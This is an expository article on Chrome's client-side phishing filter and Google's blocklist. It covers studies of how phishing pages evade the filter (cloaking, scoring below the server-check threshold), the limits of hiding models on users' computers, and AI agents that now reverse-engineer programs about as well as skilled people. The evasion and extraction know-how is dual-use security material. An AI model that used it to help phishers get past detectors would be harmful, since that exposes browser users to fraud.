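All three evasion studies altered pages that the filter would otherwise have flagged. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024) tested the filter on unaltered phishing pages and found that it missed most of them.

In May 2020, researchers visited 300 known phishing pages, and Chrome failed to score 34 per cent of them. The causes they identified included failures to load the model and failures to extract a page's features within half a second, after which Chrome gives up. Chrome flagged 14 per cent of the pages it did score, or about 9 per cent of all 300.

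The detection rate is uncertain. In a separate test of 100 pages, also in May 2020, the older classifier detected 4 per cent. The paper again gives a detection rate of 14 per cent for the latest version in its comparison, which used different pages. At either rate, most phishers did not need to reverse engineer the filter, because their pages would have passed anyway. The researchers did not measure false alarms, so their results don't show whether Google was deliberately accepting many misses to avoid blocking legitimate sites.

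Google changed the filter during the study. Until September 2020, Chrome's code fixed the threshold at 0.5. After that, Google sent the threshold with the model, and the researchers observed values of about 0.9, 0.2 and then 0.5 again. They tested a new set of pages each time the older classifier's model changed, which gave six tests between September 2019 and April 2023. Lei and colleagues, by contrast, say that Google retrains the model daily. Frequent retraining does not make an attacker's knowledge outdated if users rarely receive a different model.

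The time limit also restricts how complex the filter can be. Pourmohamad and colleagues conclude that a filter in the browser has to be fast and fairly simple, use only information available on the user's computer, and work against phishing in general. Its owner can therefore add less complexity to protect it than the owner of a detector that runs on a server. The measurements end in April 2023, so they do not describe the filter's accuracy in 2026.

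### What Google's servers add

A server can analyze a page for longer than the browser can and use information the browser lacks, such as who registered the site's domain. Once the server identifies a phishing page, Google can add it to a blocklist that protects users of Chrome, Firefox and Safari.

Pourmohamad and colleagues measured the effect on this blocklist with 735 harmless imitations of phishing sites. They reported some directly to Google and left Chrome to discover the others. Some sites used cloaking, which shows harmless content to visitors that appear to be automated scanners. The table shows how many sites the desktop version of Chrome blocked within seven days.

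| Test sites | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020, reported to Google | 310 | 315 |
| May 2020, not reported | 1 | 175 |
| April 2023, not reported, login form, no cloaking | 57 | 105 |
| April 2023, not reported, login form, cloaking | 4 | 70 |
| April 2023, not reported, no login form shown at first | 0 | 70 |

In 2020, Google blocked almost every site that the researchers reported, including 104 of the 105 for which they had switched off the older classifier. That classifier contributed almost nothing to the blocklist. By 2023, Chrome's own detection led Google to block about half of the uncloaked login sites, but none within the first half hour and only 10 per cent within the first hour. Earlier research cited in the paper found that 75 per cent of victims reach a phishing page before it is blocked.

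A phishing site that uses cloaking may send a harmless page to a server that checks it, while the victim's browser receives the phishing page. Running part of the detector on the user's computer helps with this problem, even though it exposes the model.

The evasion studies do not show how well the server's checks would have worked on their altered pages. In Liang and colleagues' account, a page that scores below the threshold never triggers a request to the server, so evading the browser's model also avoids the server's closer inspection. Google might still learn of the page from a user's report or find it independently. Miao and colleagues kept their pages on a local server to prevent them from leaking and modified Chromium to classify local pages, so Google's servers could not inspect them. Pourmohamad and colleagues did involve the servers, but they did not alter their test sites to evade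 the browser's model.

The studies also disagree about what happens when the browser's model flags a page. Liang and colleagues say Chrome blocks the page only after the server confirms that it is phishing. Miao and colleagues later say the same of the older classifier. Pourmohamad and colleagues say Chrome warns the user while it reports the page to Google. If the first account is right, the browser's model mainly selects pages for the server to check.

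Google could hide the whole model by running it on its own servers, but Chrome would then have to send information about every page users visit. The existing system already sends the address and features of pages it wrongly suspects. Chrome's optional Enhanced Protection setting checks addresses with Google in real time, except those on a local list of popular safe sites. In the 2023 test, Chrome blocked 23 of 35 uncloaked login sites with this setting, compared with 34 of 70 under standard protection.

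### Hiding a model on the user's computer

Liang and colleagues considered two other ways Google could have hidden the filter, by keeping the relevant code private or by obfuscating it. They expected both to make reverse engineering harder but not to prevent it, because an attacker who controls the computer can watch the program as it runs. They called protecting such classifiers an open problem.

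Encryption has the same limitation, as Cylance's encrypted model showed. The owner can replace a leaked model, but the attacker receives the replacement along with every other user. Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore realistic for these detectors, and the owner should test them against an attacker who has the model.

Concealment can still deter people who lack the skill or time to analyse a large program, but AI tools have begun to reduce the skill and time required.

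### AI tools make reverse engineering cheaper

In *Humans vs. Machines* (October 2026), Doria, De Rosa and colleagues compared AI agents with people at working out what a compiled program does. They gave nine language models two small programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study. The models could use professional reverse engineering software but could not run the programs. Each model made five attempts per program, and each analysis earned up to seven points for what it explained correctly.

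The table gives the average scores of the three best models and of the ten people who gained points fastest on each program.

| Analyst | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |

The three models took an average of about 11 minutes per program, while the people took 75 minutes on the first and 47 on the second. The other six models did much worse, with averages between 0 and 3.6. Kimi K3's weights are public, so someone with enough hardware could use it without a provider's permission.

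Weaker models can also do well if someone prepares the material. Gemma 4 31B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, averaged 3.2 points on the first program when it had to find the relevant code itself and 6.8 when the researchers gave it a readable reconstruction of the whole program. On the second program, no model made a similar gain that raised it to the level of the best people.

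Large programs remain difficult. The successful agents retrieved a lot of code and kept it in working memory, rereading little. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs to see how far this approach could go. Depending on the group of programs, between 1.9 and 39.1 per cent were too large to fit in one million tokens (word fragments), even in a compact form. Chromium has more than 10 million lines of source code, which at ten tokens a line would be about 100 million tokens, or 100 times that limit.

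Chrome's source code is public and searchable, so an agent would not have to read all of it. Miao and colleagues found the image classifier by searching for likely keywords and then watching which functions ran when Chrome blocked a page. The agents in the October study could search for keywords but could not watch which functions ran, so their results do not show how quickly an agent could repeat the work on Chrome.

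In November 2026, Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* reported that the security firm Intezer had used AI agents to rebuild the source code of larger programs: the messaging program Slack, Apple's file manager Finder and a piece of malware. The rebuilt Slack worked well enough for the researchers to add a feature to it. The rebuilt malware was 92.8 per cent similar in structure to the original, and the researchers checked separately whether its functions behaved the same way. The rebuilt Finder still had gaps, including features that depended on other parts of the operating system. Intezer did not publish how long the work took or what it cost, and it recommended obfuscation to make such work harder.

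Mandel et al. (2026) argue in *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* that falling costs also upset a legal balance. Copyright and trade secret law broadly permit reverse engineering, but its expense once limited how much of it people did. Agents often cost $20 a month or less, and novices can use them. A vendor that relied on this expense to protect a detector can expect more people to try reverse engineering it, although they still bear the legal risk.

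Some steps will not speed up as much. Recovering Chrome's hashed features took hours of computing to hash guesses, and an agent that reads code faster would not shorten that. Intezer's agents could not download Slack's server, so they built a substitute from Slack's documentation and the traffic between the program and the real server. A similar substitute for Safe Browsing could answer Chrome's requests in the right format, but it would not contain Google's classifier.
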